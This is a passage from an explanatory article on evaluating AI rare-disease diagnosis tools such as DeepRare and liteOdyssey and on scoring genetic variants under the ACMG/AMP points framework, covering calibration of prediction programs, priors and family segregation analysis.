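In the similar-disease cases, even weighing the evidence perfectly might not have helped. One patient had a disorder caused by changes in the CTCF gene, and DeepRare proposed Cornelia de Lange syndrome. The specialists called this the most astute prediction possible from the patient's features, because only a molecular test could tell the two apart. The newborn had CPS1 deficiency, which is usually distinguished from OTC deficiency by a urine test for orotic acid, but the input did not include one.

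The specialists gave each case a single label, so 5% probably understates how often these explanations contained false statements. In another published example, the patient's features included focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a kidney disease that was also the correct diagnosis. DeepRare ranked CREST syndrome first, citing widened blood vessels and Raynaud phenomenon, neither of which was in the patient's list of features. The specialists described this as a problem with how DeepRare weighed the evidence, but anyone comparing the explanation with the record could have caught the unlisted features.

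The facts are still worth checking, especially those about the patient, but a reviewer also has to consider the case as a whole. They can look up the most specific findings separately, ask which ones the proposed disease leaves unexplained, and find out which test would distinguish it from the closest alternative diagnoses. This takes more expertise than opening links, and a reviewer who is new to the disease may not have it.

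### A diagnostic procedure that clinicians can edit

In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rules for weighing evidence visible. Their system, liteOdyssey, is a general-purpose language model that follows a long written procedure and uses a set of biomedical databases. Clinicians can read the procedure, object to a rule and change it without retraining the model.

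The team started with an expert's usual method and had a model apply it to 50 solved cases. A second model looked for where the reasoning had gone wrong and proposed a correction. A clinician accepted the correction only if it was medically sound and did not make the overall results worse. Of the 42 rounds, 17 led to a change.

The finished procedure has eight phases. The model forms a first impression from the most specific features, gathers candidate genes, and checks how well each gene's link to disease is established. It then compares the leading diseases with the patient, rates its confidence, and searches again if something remains unexplained. Finally, it compares the leading disease with its closest alternatives and writes its list.

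Several rules address the kind of weighing error that DeepRare made. One is that a disease matching a single striking feature should not outrank a disease that explains much more of the patient's illness. Another is that a disease should get extra weight if it alone explains a hallmark finding. These rules could conflict in a case like the hypophosphatasia case, where a single blood result mattered more than the widespread pain. Because the procedure is written down, clinicians can see the conflict and decide which rule to follow.

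On 1,243 public cases, liteOdyssey ranked the correct disease first in 59.3%, compared with 26.5% for the same model without the procedure or databases. The gain was almost the same for diseases that had not appeared among the 50 development cases. Access to databases accounted for part of it. On LIRICAL, one of the two public collections, Recall@1 was 34.3% for the model alone, 44.9% with a better prompt and access to the databases, and 55.9% with the full system. (These three figures use a stricter scoring method.)

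The gain was much smaller for patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), a US program for people whom standard medical workups have failed to diagnose. Among 515 UDN patients whom the network eventually diagnosed, liteOdyssey had a Recall@1 of 20.4%, against 16.7% for the model alone. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, so the true gain could be very small. Recall@5 was 31.8%, against 25.6%. The team had used 50 of these patients to adapt the procedure, but the improvement was similar in the other 465.

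Public cases often come from published reports, which tend to describe typical patients in detail, while patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN) are more likely to have unusual or incomplete presentations. A 20% success rate may still be useful for them. VUMC News' *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025) describes an earlier study of 90 UDN patients in which two older language models included the exact diagnosis in 13.3% and 10.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% for past clinical review.

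### How many wrong proposals a team must reject

The percentages mean very different amounts of work. This table counts only the first answer for each patient, and its numbers are calculated from the Recall@1 figures.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Wrong per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cases, model alone | 329 | 914 | 2.8 |
| Public cases, liteOdyssey | 737 | 506 | 0.7 |
| UDN patients, model alone | 86 | 429 | 5.0 |
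| UDN patients, liteOdyssey | 105 | 410 | 3.9 |

A team that relied on the public results would expect most of the AI's first answers to be right, but with the UDN patients it would have to reject about four wrong answers for each right one.

Teams can find more diagnoses by reading further down the list, but this takes much more work. The first five answers included the right disease for about 164 UDN patients, 59 more than the first answer alone. To find those 59, a team reviewing every list in full would have to consider another 2,060 proposals, or about 35 for each extra diagnosis. The ratio would probably be worse for patients who are still undiagnosed, because some of them have diseases that nobody has described yet.

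Confidence ratings could reduce this work if they reliably identified wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in 85 cases the model had solved alone but got wrong with liteOdyssey, 70 of the wrong answers had low or moderate confidence. This is encouraging, but they do not report how many correct answers had equally low ratings. If many did, a team that skipped low-confidence answers would also miss correct diagnoses.

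### Whether the explanation shows how the model decided

BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a blog post about DeepRare, describes a shift from "black box accuracy" to AI that people can interpret. People seem to value this. In *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (2026), a blinded study of treatment advice for rare diseases, experts preferred the new system most strongly for how well they could trace its reasoning, at 95.5%. However, this preference does not show that the reasoning is correct or that it produced the answer.

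DeepRare's model writes its final explanation after earlier steps have proposed and screened the diseases. The researchers prompt it to explain why each diagnosis fits and to cite as many sources as it can without inventing any. This encourages the model to argue for each disease, and they don't ask it for evidence against any of them. They also tell it not to name its self-check as a type of source, although it receives the results of that check, so readers can't easily tell which statements came from the self-check. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) divides the work further, with separate agents for diagnosing, narrating and verifying.

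A record of tool calls is more reliable evidence than the AI's explanation, at least of what the system looked up. In one liteOdyssey case, the model alone correctly named Nijmegen breakage syndrome, but the full system chose a close look-alike, Cernunnos deficiency. The record includes the literature search that turned up Cernunnos deficiency and the comparison in which the model chose it over Nijmegen breakage syndrome. A clinician can find where the case went wrong, although the error is much easier to recognise once they know the correct diagnosis.

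A complete record of an AI's searches doesn't show how much each result influenced the ranking. *GraphRareBench* (2026) gave two AI agents one tool for general information about diseases and another for evidence related to the patient. The agent that used the patient-specific tool more often, an average of 2.11 times per case compared with 0.49, had slightly worse rankings, although looking up more evidence about the patient may seem more careful.

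An AI's explanation can contain mistakes even when its answer is right. The LA-MARRVEL system uses a language model to reorder another program's list of candidate genes. *LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents two cases in which the system moved the correct gene to first place, from 26th and 13th. In the first, the model listed "excellent phenotype match" under PP1, the ACMG/AMP code for a variant that follows the disease through a family. A reviewer who copied that code into the patient's classification would be counting family evidence that the explanation did not contain. In the second, the model counted a pointed chin as a related feature while describing it as the opposite of the patient's short chin.

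A reviewer who found those mistakes might reasonably distrust the answer, yet the gene was correct in both cases. An error in the explanation is a good reason to look more closely at a candidate, but not enough to rule it out. The reordering could also do harm, since it moved 20 of 229 correct genes out of first place across three groups of patients.

Changing the input is a better way to find out what a model's answer depends on. When Lee and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the prompt, performance fell most without the patient's phenotype. That result is an average across many patients, but a team could try something similar for a single case by removing the finding listed as decisive in the model's explanation and running the model again several times. If the same disease still comes first, the original answer may have depended on other information.

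A team can sometimes confirm a diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it. When Brownstein read the papers behind the S1PR1 hypothesis, she was judging whether the argument was sound, which did not depend on how the model had found the gene. The model's method matters more when a team has to decide how far to trust its next answer. A model that found the right gene by matching the patient to a similar old case may fail on a patient with no such match, even if its explanation is just as convincing.

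## Scoring the evidence for a variant

A clinical laboratory classifies the variant again instead of copying the model's conclusion into its report, however convincing the argument looks. It uses the ACMG/AMP framework, which the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published in 2015. The framework has 28 criteria. One applies if the variant is missing from large databases of the general population, another if computer programs predict that it is harmful, and others cover family data, experiments and earlier patients. Each criterion that a variant meets counts as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong evidence.

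The framework estimates the probability that a variant causes a particular disease. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (Laner) distinguishes this from the probability that a patient's diagnosis is correct.

### Odds, points and classes

The 2015 rules classified variants using fixed combinations of evidence. For instance, one strong and one moderate criterion made a variant likely pathogenic, as did three moderate ones. The committee had not used probability theory to choose these combinations, but in 2018 Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues found in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* that most of them were consistent with it.

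Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. The team assumed that the factor for each level of strength was a fixed power of the factor for the level below, and tried different powers. Many recipes for the same class came out equally strong when the power was exactly 2, but not at any other value they tried. The team noticed that many recipes differed only in replacing one piece of evidence with two from the next level down. Two equal pieces multiply the odds by the square of one piece's factor, so these recipes match when each level's factor is the square of the one below.

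Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Tavtigian and colleagues set very strong evidence at 350 to 1, meaning it multiplies the existing odds by 350. The multiplier for each weaker level is the square root of the one above it, which gives 18.7 for strong evidence, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting.

Multiplying such numbers by hand is awkward. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) replaced them with points that a laboratory can add: 1 for supporting evidence, 2 for moderate, 4 for strong and 8 for very strong. Evidence that the variant is harmless takes points away. One point multiplies the odds by about 2.08, and for a total of n points the formulas are:

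Multiplier = 350^(n/8)

Probability = (multiplier × prior) / ((multiplier − 1) × prior + 1)

The prior is the probability that the variant is pathogenic before anyone has counted the evidence, and the usual figure is 10%. The formulas then give these results:

| Points | Odds multiplied by | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Uncertain |
| 1 | 2.08 | 19% | Uncertain |
| 2 | 4.33 | 32% | Uncertain |
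| 3 | 9.0 | 50% | Uncertain |
| 4 | 18.7 | 68% | Uncertain |
| 5 | 38.9 | 81% | Uncertain |
| 6 | 80.9 | 90% | Likely pathogenic |
| 8 | 350 | 97.5% | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 | 1,514 | 99.4% | Pathogenic |

A variant with 6 to 9 points is likely pathogenic, and one with 10 or more is pathogenic. A variant that scores below zero is likely benign or, if the score is low enough, benign. *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024), the rules for UK laboratories, require more than one criterion for any of these classes, unless the variant is so common that it must be benign. A variant with a single very strong piece of evidence, worth 8 points, therefore stays uncertain until a second piece supports it.

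Two of the 18 rules for combining evidence did not fit the arithmetic. One classed a variant as pathogenic on two strong pieces of evidence, although these give only a 97.5% probability of being pathogenic. Another classed a variant as only likely pathogenic on one very strong and one moderate piece, although these give 99.4%. Points also handle conflicting evidence better. The 2015 rules classed a variant as uncertain if the evidence was contradictory, but did not define how strong the contradiction had to be. With points, evidence against pathogenicity lowers the total. Switching to points changes the class of few variants. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* rescored 6,606 variants with points, and 299 (4.5%) moved to a different class.

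Someone still has to decide which criteria apply. A frameshift can earn 8 points because it usually disables the gene, but Durkie and colleagues allow those points only where losing the gene's function is a known cause of the disease, and not where the altered protein causes harm by doing something new. In Kyra's disease the elongated protein is toxic, so software that gave every frameshift 8 points would have scored her variant on the wrong grounds. Laner corrects a series of classifications with similar errors, including one that called a variant likely pathogenic on evidence worth at most 2 points.

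### An invented variant with 3 points

Suppose a six-year-old girl has seizures and delayed speech. An AI model has searched her data and proposed a missense variant, a change that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another, as the cause. Other missense variants in the same gene are known to cause a dominant childhood epilepsy. Nobody has yet checked whether her parents carry this one.

The variant is absent from gnomAD, a database whose current version covers single-letter changes in 807,162 people. That earns 1 point for rarity. AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the effects of missense variants, scores it 0.94, which is worth 2 points. Together, the 3 points multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9, giving odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance that the variant is pathogenic. It is therefore classified as a variant of uncertain significance.

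Under the 2015 framework, doctors should not base clinical decisions on a variant of uncertain significance. The girl's variant needs 3 more points to be classified as likely pathogenic, or 7 more to be classified as pathogenic. Those points could come from tests on her parents or from laboratory experiments.

Another laboratory might give the girl's variant a different total. In 2020 ClinGen, a US-funded consortium that refines the framework, proposed cutting the default score for rarity from 2 points to 1. UK laboratories tested the change and decided to keep 2 points until a new standard arrives. In the UK, the girl's variant would have 4 points and a 68% probability of being pathogenic. It would still be classed as uncertain, but a variant with 5 points in the US could have 6 in the UK on the same evidence and be classed as likely pathogenic.

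### What a prediction score is worth

To turn a program's scores into points, researchers have to check them against variants whose effects are already known, because a score of 0.94 from AlphaMissense, for example, does not mean a 94% chance of disease. ClinGen now recommends the method that Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues developed in *Evidence-based calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* (2022).

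The study began with 11,834 rare missense variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign. For each possible score, it compared how common similar scores were among the pathogenic and benign variants. For example, if 12% of pathogenic variants and 2% of benign ones score in a certain range, a score in that range multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 6.

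The researchers also had to choose a prior. Pathogenic variants are heavily overrepresented in ClinVar because laboratories submit what they find in patients, so the team used gnomAD as a reference and estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic. This is less than half the usual 10%, so they required stronger evidence for each point. A program's score has to multiply the odds of pathogenicity by at least 2.41 to earn 1 point, by 5.79 to earn 2 and by 33.5 to earn 4. A total of 6 points still leads to a 90% probability that the variant is pathogenic.

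The team also set the thresholds cautiously. A score qualified only if it and every higher score met the requirement, even at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. The team then checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar during the following year. All but one of the programs performed as well as their points required, and that one missed narrowly.

Laboratories had often used the cut-offs suggested by the programs' developers, and some of these were very poor. CADD, a widely used program, had a suggested cut-off of 20. Benign variants were about six times more likely than pathogenic ones to score exactly 20, so that score was evidence that a variant was benign. At their usual cut-offs, CADD marked 65% of the rare missense variants in gnomAD as damaging, and SIFT, an older program, marked 50%. Even when CADD, SIFT and a third program, PolyPhen-2, all just reached their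 cut-offs, their agreement was not strong enough evidence for even one point.

AlphaMissense is newer and uses techniques from protein structure prediction. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, applied the same method to it and obtained these values:

| AlphaMissense score | Points |
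|---|---|
| 0.990 or more | +4 |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | +3 |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | +2 |
| 0.792 to 0.905 | +1 |
| 0.170 to 0.791 | 0 |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | −1 |
| 0.071 to 0.099 | −2 |
| 0.070 or less | −3 |

AlphaMissense labels a variant "likely pathogenic" from a score of 0.564, which is worth no points. In a clinical report, the same phrase implies 6 points and at least two kinds of evidence. A language model that repeats the AlphaMissense label could mislead a reviewer who knows only the clinical meaning.

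AlphaMissense and the two other new programs the team calibrated were at best modestly better than the four it had recommended before. None of them can give more than 4 points towards pathogenicity. Bergquist and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether a program can make a genetic diagnosis alone, since clinical rules do not let any other single source of evidence do that either. The one exception is a high frequency in the population, which can show by itself that a variant is benign.

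High scores are also common enough that an AI model can nearly always find one. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024) examined the genomes of 300 patients with suspected rare diseases. The typical patient had about 75 rare missense variants in disease genes. One of these had a score worth 4 points, three to five had scores in the moderate range, and another three to five had scores in the supporting range. Most of the 4-point variants listed in ClinVar had uncertain or conflicting classifications, and 7 to 10% were classified as benign or likely benign.

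The points are an average over thousands of genes, so a program's scores can be given too much weight in one gene and too little in another. Where enough variants in a gene have known effects, researchers can calibrate the program for that gene alone. *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance* did this with AlphaMissense for TSC2, one of the genes behind tuberous sclerosis. Most rare disease genes have too few variants with known effects for this.

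### When a program has seen the answers

Calibration can overstate how well a program performs if the program was trained on the variants used to test it, a problem researchers call circularity. A program trained on ClinVar may have partly memorized ClinVar's classifications, so its accuracy on those variants is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

Pejaver and colleagues excluded from their evaluation every variant they could find in the programs' training data. Some programs combine the scores of others, so the team also excluded the variants used to train those other programs. But they did not exclude whole genes. A program may have learned that most reported variants in a certain gene are pathogenic, and could then score a new variant in that gene correctly from the gene alone.

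AlphaMissense did not train directly on ClinVar's labels, but it did use variants seen in gnomAD as examples of harmless ones. Bergquist and colleagues suspect that this may have affected how few gnomAD variants it rates as harmful, though they could not tell. If AlphaMissense has learned to treat variants found in the population as harmless, its score may partly reflect rarity, for which the invented girl's variant already has a point. If the two overlapped completely, she would have 2 points instead of 3, and a probability of 32%. The real overlap is probably much smaller, but nobody has measured it for her variant.

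A laboratory may also have classified a variant as pathogenic partly because a prediction program gave it a high score. If researchers later use that classification to test the same program, the test is circular. Stenton and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration assumes such influence was small. That was fairly reasonable for variants classified before 2020, when a prediction counted for at most 1 point, but it will become less reasonable as laboratories submit classifications in which predictions contributed up to 4 points. Both teams therefore want laboratories to record which program and version they used, so that researchers can exclude those variants from future tests.

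A language model can also cause an existing classification to be counted again as new evidence. In the Boston study, the table given to the model included ClinVar's classification of each variant. If ClinVar lists a variant as pathogenic and the model then proposes it, the proposal adds no evidence beyond the ClinVar entry. The 2015 framework had a criterion that gave credit when a reputable source called a variant pathogenic without making its evidence available. Laner now calls that criterion invalid. Durkie and colleagues require laboratories to classify a variant independently of published classifications, although a laboratory may ask another for the data behind its conclusion. By the same reasoning, laboratories should give no points for an AI model's opinion but may give them for a family or experiment that the model finds in the literature.

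### Rules against counting evidence twice

The points formula assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others. If two criteria reflect the same underlying fact, adding their points overstates the evidence. An error of 1 point doubles the odds, and an error of 2 points more than quadruples them.

ClinGen's recommendations deal with the most obvious overlaps:

- A laboratory should use one prediction program for missense variants and choose it before seeing the scores.
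- A prediction and a criterion for variants in a critical part of the protein may add up to no more than 4 points, because programs already take the location into account.
- A program that uses population frequency directly should not be combined with separate points for rarity.

Under the UK guidelines, the points for a de novo variant already depend on how well the gene matches the patient's features, so the laboratory may not count that match again. A variant that has earned points for disabling the gene cannot earn more for a program's prediction that it is harmful. The guidelines also allow a missense variant to earn points for both a prediction and a laboratory test of the protein, because the prediction relies largely on evolutionary comparison and the test measures the protein itself.

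Choosing the program in advance matters because a laboratory that consults several can report whichever result gives the strongest evidence that the variant is harmful. Suppose that each of four programs wrongly gives 2 points to 5% of harmless variants. If their errors were independent, about 19% of harmless variants would get 2 points from at least one program. The real figure would be lower, since the programs tend to make the same mistakes, but it would still be above 5%. An AI model with access to many databases may quote the most impressive score in its explanation without being told to. A reviewer can avoid this problem by ignoring the quoted score and looking up the one from the laboratory's usual program.

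Agreement between prediction programs adds little evidence. According to the framework's text, as reproduced by Clinical Genomics, many of these programs use the same or very similar inputs, and the prediction criterion can be used only once per variant.

### The best of thousands of variants

These rules all concern which criteria a laboratory may combine, not how it came to consider the variant, which matters a great deal when an AI model has picked that variant from thousands.

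If exactly one of 100 variants is harmful, each starts with a 1% chance of being the harmful one. If a program then flags the harmful variant and nine harmless ones, each of the ten flagged variants has a 10% chance. The flag has multiplied the odds by 11, which is worth a little over 3 points.

A laboratory that receives only the ten flagged variants might reasonably start with a prior of 10%. If it then adds 3 points because the program flagged them, each variant appears to have about a 50% probability of being harmful. That would mean about five of the ten are harmful, when only one is. The laboratory would get the correct figure of 10% by either starting from 1% and counting the flag or starting from 10% and leaving the flag out.

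A high score is still valid evidence even if it is the reason the variant was chosen. But adding points for the score is a mistake if the prior already includes it. The same applies to the match with the patient's phenotype, which can add a point when the features are highly specific to one gene.

Return to the girl with seizures. Suppose that the laboratory adds 1 point for a close match between her features and the gene, which brings her variant to 4 points and 68%. But the AI model chose the variant because it had a high prediction score and matched her features. If the 10% prior is fair only because of that choice, both items are already in it. Only the point for rarity is left, and the probability is 19%. (Even that assumes the model did not also select for rarity, which the filters before it almost certainly did.)

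It is hard to know whether 10% is the right starting point for such a variant. Tavtigian and colleagues justified it with the example of a laboratory that tests a panel of relevant genes, finds about ten variants and expects one to be pathogenic. They also noted that 10% roughly matched measurements for certain kinds of variant in BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes linked to breast cancer risk. Their third reason was that the framework must class a variant without any evidence as uncertain, which means a probability between 10% and 90%, so the prior cannot be below 10%. This last reason depends on how the committee defined its classes and is not evidence of how often variants are pathogenic.

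Other estimates of the prior are lower. Besides the 4.41% for rare missense variants in disease genes, Stenton and colleagues cite about 1% for such variants across all genes. The probabilities below come from the standard formula with different priors. The last row is an invented case in which one variant in a list of 1,000 is pathogenic.

| Prior | 3 points | 6 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
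| 10% | 50% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 4.41% | 29% | 79% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 7% | 60% |

With a prior of 1%, a variant classified as likely pathogenic under the framework is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. The table is somewhat too pessimistic for points from prediction programs, because Pejaver and colleagues required stronger evidence to compensate for the lower prior. Most other criteria have not been adjusted this way. The 2020 paper on the points system lists the narrow range of priors built into the system as a weakness.

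The prior can also be too low. If a patient's features are so distinctive that a doctor suspects one gene before any sequencing, a variant in that gene should have a prior above 10%. Durkie and colleagues point out that laboratories often lack the information to estimate this unless the doctor has ordered a test of one or a few genes. They advise doctors to tell the laboratory which diagnoses they are considering and how likely a single-gene cause is.

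For a variant proposed by an AI model, the prior could be the share of the model's past candidates that became part of a diagnosis. In the Boston study, this was about 20 of an estimated 752 to 2,256 candidates, or roughly 1 to 3%. Starting from 2%, a variant would need a little over 8 points of evidence that the model had not used to reach a 90% probability of being pathogenic, compared with 6 points from the usual prior. These figures are very rough because some rejected candidates may have been pathogenic but unrelated to the patient's illness, and the model's first choices were probably right more often than its later ones. A hospital could estimate the prior much better if it recorded the outcome of every candidate by rank, but the Boston team has not published such a record.

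Some systems now let a language model contribute to the score itself. *OtoVCE*, designed for inherited hearing loss, combines strengths assigned by a language model with those from fixed rules, using the same formula and 10% prior. Its designers argue that the evidence comes from largely separate sources, such as population data, experiments and patients, and that the framework limits how much purely computational evidence can count. This answers the concern about overlap between criteria well, but leaves open whether a 10% prior suits a variant that another AI model has already selected on the basis of the same evidence.

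The 6-point threshold gives some protection. The girl's variant cannot reach it on rarity and the AlphaMissense score alone, since even a maximum score, worth 4 points, plus 1 point for rarity would total only 5. The laboratory has to find more evidence, and the best additions are findings that could still have supported or contradicted the model's choice after it was made. Laner advises analysts to assume that a variant is harmless and try to refute that assumption, because people who want to find an answer tend to overlook evidence against it.

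### The draft standard and its pilot

ClinGen and three professional bodies, including the two that wrote the 2015 framework, are preparing a replacement called SVC v4.0. It uses points throughout and has flow charts to guide laboratories through each decision. One of its stated aims is to avoid counting the same evidence twice. According to ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft description of the data format, the standard sorts evidence into observations of people, the variant's location, and functional or predictive data, and caps the points from each group. The draft also makes it easier to call a variant benign, requiring −4 points instead of the −6 in current UK rules.

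In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues tested a draft of the standards on 30 variants. Curators from experienced laboratories submitted an average of 26 classifications per variant. For 28 of the 30 variants, more than 90% of the curators agreed on which of three categories applied: pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, or benign or likely benign.

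One of the two exceptions was a deletion that removes part of a protein without disturbing the rest. Sixteen curators classed it as likely pathogenic and ten as uncertain, a difference that could decide whether a family gets a diagnosis. Such deletions made up three of the four variants with the lowest agreement on a finer, seven-level scale, so the standard apparently needs clearer instructions for them.

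The organisers gave all curators the same evidence, including clinical data and estimates of how common each disease is. The pilot therefore measured whether people apply the rules the same way. Agreement would probably be lower if each laboratory had to find its own evidence, as it does with real patients. Agreement also does not show that the class is correct. For one missense variant, the rules led all 26 curators who scored it to likely benign, with a total of −1 point from predictive data, but 11 of them disagreed with that class.

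Another missense variant had an expected score of 8 points, although the poster labels its evidence "Predict data only". This seems at first to contradict the limits on prediction programs. All 25 curators classed the variant as likely pathogenic, and only two disagreed with the result. If a computer score alone had produced those 8 points, an AI model could select a variant for its score and the laboratory could then call it likely pathogenic because of that same score.

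That conclusion would be premature because the poster does not itemise the evidence. In the published calibrations, a missense prediction program can contribute no more than 4 points towards pathogenicity, so at least 4 more are unexplained. They may have come from the variant's location, for instance if other changes at the same position are known to cause disease, or the draft standard may give predictions more weight. Knowledge about other patients' variants at the same position would be clinical evidence, even if the poster groups it under prediction. The finished standard will need to specify which of these can be added together.

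Biesecker and colleagues expected a third phase of the pilot, open to all laboratories, to begin in March 2026. In October 2026, ClinGen's online calculator for the pilot still described the standard as a draft not intended for clinical use. Until a final version appears, laboratories have to classify patients' variants under the 2015 framework and its later amendments.

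## Testing relatives: does the variant follow the disease?

If the variant causes the girl's epilepsy, relatives with the same epilepsy should carry it and healthy relatives should not. Geneticists call this check segregation analysis. It takes little work, because the laboratory only has to read one position in each relative's DNA. In *Implementation of a medical genomics program for rare diseases in Uruguay*, the clinic tested relatives by Sanger sequencing when the result could help classify a variant or when a relative without symptoms might benefit from knowing.

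Suppose the girl's father had similar seizures as a child and her younger brother has them now. Her older sister is 15, well past the age when this epilepsy begins, and has never had a seizure. The AI model's only input was the girl's own DNA.

### From a family tree to a ratio

The team starts by drawing a pedigree, a family tree that shows who is ill and how everyone is related. It then decides who counts as affected, preferably before anyone sees the relatives' DNA results. Otherwise the team might be tempted to reinterpret a sister's old fainting spell as a seizure after learning that she carries the variant.

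Healthy people who may still develop the disease are harder to classify. *EMD missense variant causes X-linked isolated dilated cardiomyopathy*, a family study of a heart muscle disease, classified men with the disease as affected at any age, healthy men aged 60 or over as unaffected, and younger healthy men as "unknown".

After testing the relatives, the team counts the informative transmissions. A parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random. A transmission is informative if its outcome could have contradicted the idea that the variant causes the disease.

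The girl's own result doesn't count as evidence, because her variant is the reason the family is being tested. If the variant had nothing to do with epilepsy, she would be as likely to have inherited it from her healthy mother as from her father, so the chance of finding it in him would be 1/2. If he has it, the brother has a 1/2 chance of inheriting it and the sister a 1/2 chance of not inheriting it. The chance of all three results is therefore 1/8. If the variant always causes this epilepsy and nothing else does, the same results are certain, so they are eight times as likely as they would be if the variant were unrelated.

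For m informative transmissions, the formulas are:

Likelihood ratio = 1 / (1/2)^m = 2^m

LOD score = log10(2^m) ≈ 0.30 × m

The LOD score is the same ratio on a logarithmic scale, so the girl's family has a score of 0.90. Researchers looking for an unknown disease gene want a much higher score, because a search of the whole genome produces many chance matches. *The Increasing Importance of Gene-Based Analyses* gives 3.3 as the usual threshold, which takes 11 transmissions. A laboratory classifying a variant in a known disease gene can accept a much lower score.

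Relatives who were never tested can still count as evidence if their carrier status can be inferred. FutureLearn's *Analysing segregation data*, a course from St George's, University of London, describes a family in which an affected uncle had died untested. His son carried the rare variant and must have inherited it from him, so the uncle counted as a carrier. An affected aunt had also died, but she had no affected children, so nobody could tell whether she had carried it. Her healthy daughter did not have the variant. It would have had to pass through two transmissions to reach her, each with a probability of 1/2, so she had a 3/4 chance of not inheriting it. Combined with four other transmissions, each with a probability of 1/2, this gave a probability of about 1 in 21 that the whole pattern arose by chance.

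### One family, two scores

In 2016 Jarvik and Browning proposed thresholds for turning these probabilities into levels of evidence. They are stricter for a single family, where a hidden variant nearby could be the real cause. ClinGen's newer guidance, Biesecker, Byrne and colleagues (2023), in *ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity*, simply gives 1 point for each transmission in a dominant disease, up to a limit of 5. This table converts the 2016 levels to points:

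| Transmissions | Ratio | LOD score | 2016, one family | 2016, several families | ClinGen guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.20 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.51 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The girl's variant had 3 points and a 50% probability of being pathogenic. Under the 2016 thresholds, her family adds 1 point, for a total of 4 and a probability of 68%, so the variant stays uncertain. Under the ClinGen guidance, her family adds 3 points, for a total of 6 and a probability of 90%, which makes the variant likely pathogenic.

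UK laboratories would reach 4 points because ACGS (2024) keeps the 2016 thresholds. It gives 2 points for rarity but at most 1 for a prediction program's result, so the girl's variant starts from 3 points in the UK too.

The ClinGen score is closer to the arithmetic. Three transmissions multiply the odds by 8, while a single point multiplies them by only 2.08. The girl's odds therefore rise from 1 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%, just short of the 90% needed. The score comes out slightly higher because three points multiply the odds by 9. Biesecker and colleagues suggest rebuilding the scale on a factor of exactly 2 per point, with a prior of 12.5%. Six points would then still give 90%.

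Panels for individual genes have set their own rules. For inherited heart muscle diseases linked to the MYH7 gene, *Adaptation and validation of the ACMG/AMP variant classification framework* requires three transmissions for supporting evidence, five for moderate and seven for strong. In *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria*, which covers an inherited eye disease, three transmissions count as strong evidence. Three transmissions, a ratio of 8, can therefore be worth 1 point in one gene and 4 in another.

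Testing relatives can also produce strong evidence against a variant. If the girl's affected brother had lacked it, the variant would have lost 4 points under the ClinGen guidance. Even with the points for her father and sister, the total would have been 1, and the variant would have remained uncertain, with a 19% probability of being pathogenic.

### Why family and phenotype share a limit

Family evidence overlaps with another criterion, the specificity of the patient's phenotype. Biesecker and colleagues illustrate this with cystinosis, a recessive disease. Testing finds causal CTNS variants in 95.8% of patients with typical cystinosis, and no other gene is known to cause it. If a child with typical cystinosis has two rare CTNS variants, one from each parent, clinicians can be almost certain that the gene is responsible before they test a sibling.

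An affected sibling would almost certainly have inherited the same two copies of CTNS, along with every harmless variant on them, so finding the variants in the sibling adds almost nothing to what the phenotype already shows. Segregation and phenotype both mainly identify the gene, so the guidance does not allow points for segregation in such a disease.

Evidence from relatives adds more when several genes can cause a disease. The phenotype points then depend on the gene's diagnostic yield, which is the share of patients with exactly these features whose disease comes from that gene. About 70% of people with Cockayne syndrome, a severe developmental disease, have pathogenic variants in ERCC6, so a new ERCC6 variant in a patient with the syndrome gets 4 points. An affected sibling with the same variants adds 2. Phenotype and family evidence together are limited to 5 points, so the total is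 5 instead of 6.

The limit of five points is one short of the six needed to classify a variant as likely pathogenic. Because a laboratory could have the right gene but the wrong variant, it must also find some evidence about the variant itself, such as an experiment or a computer prediction. The girl's variant meets this requirement, since 3 of its 6 points come from its rarity and AlphaMissense's prediction.

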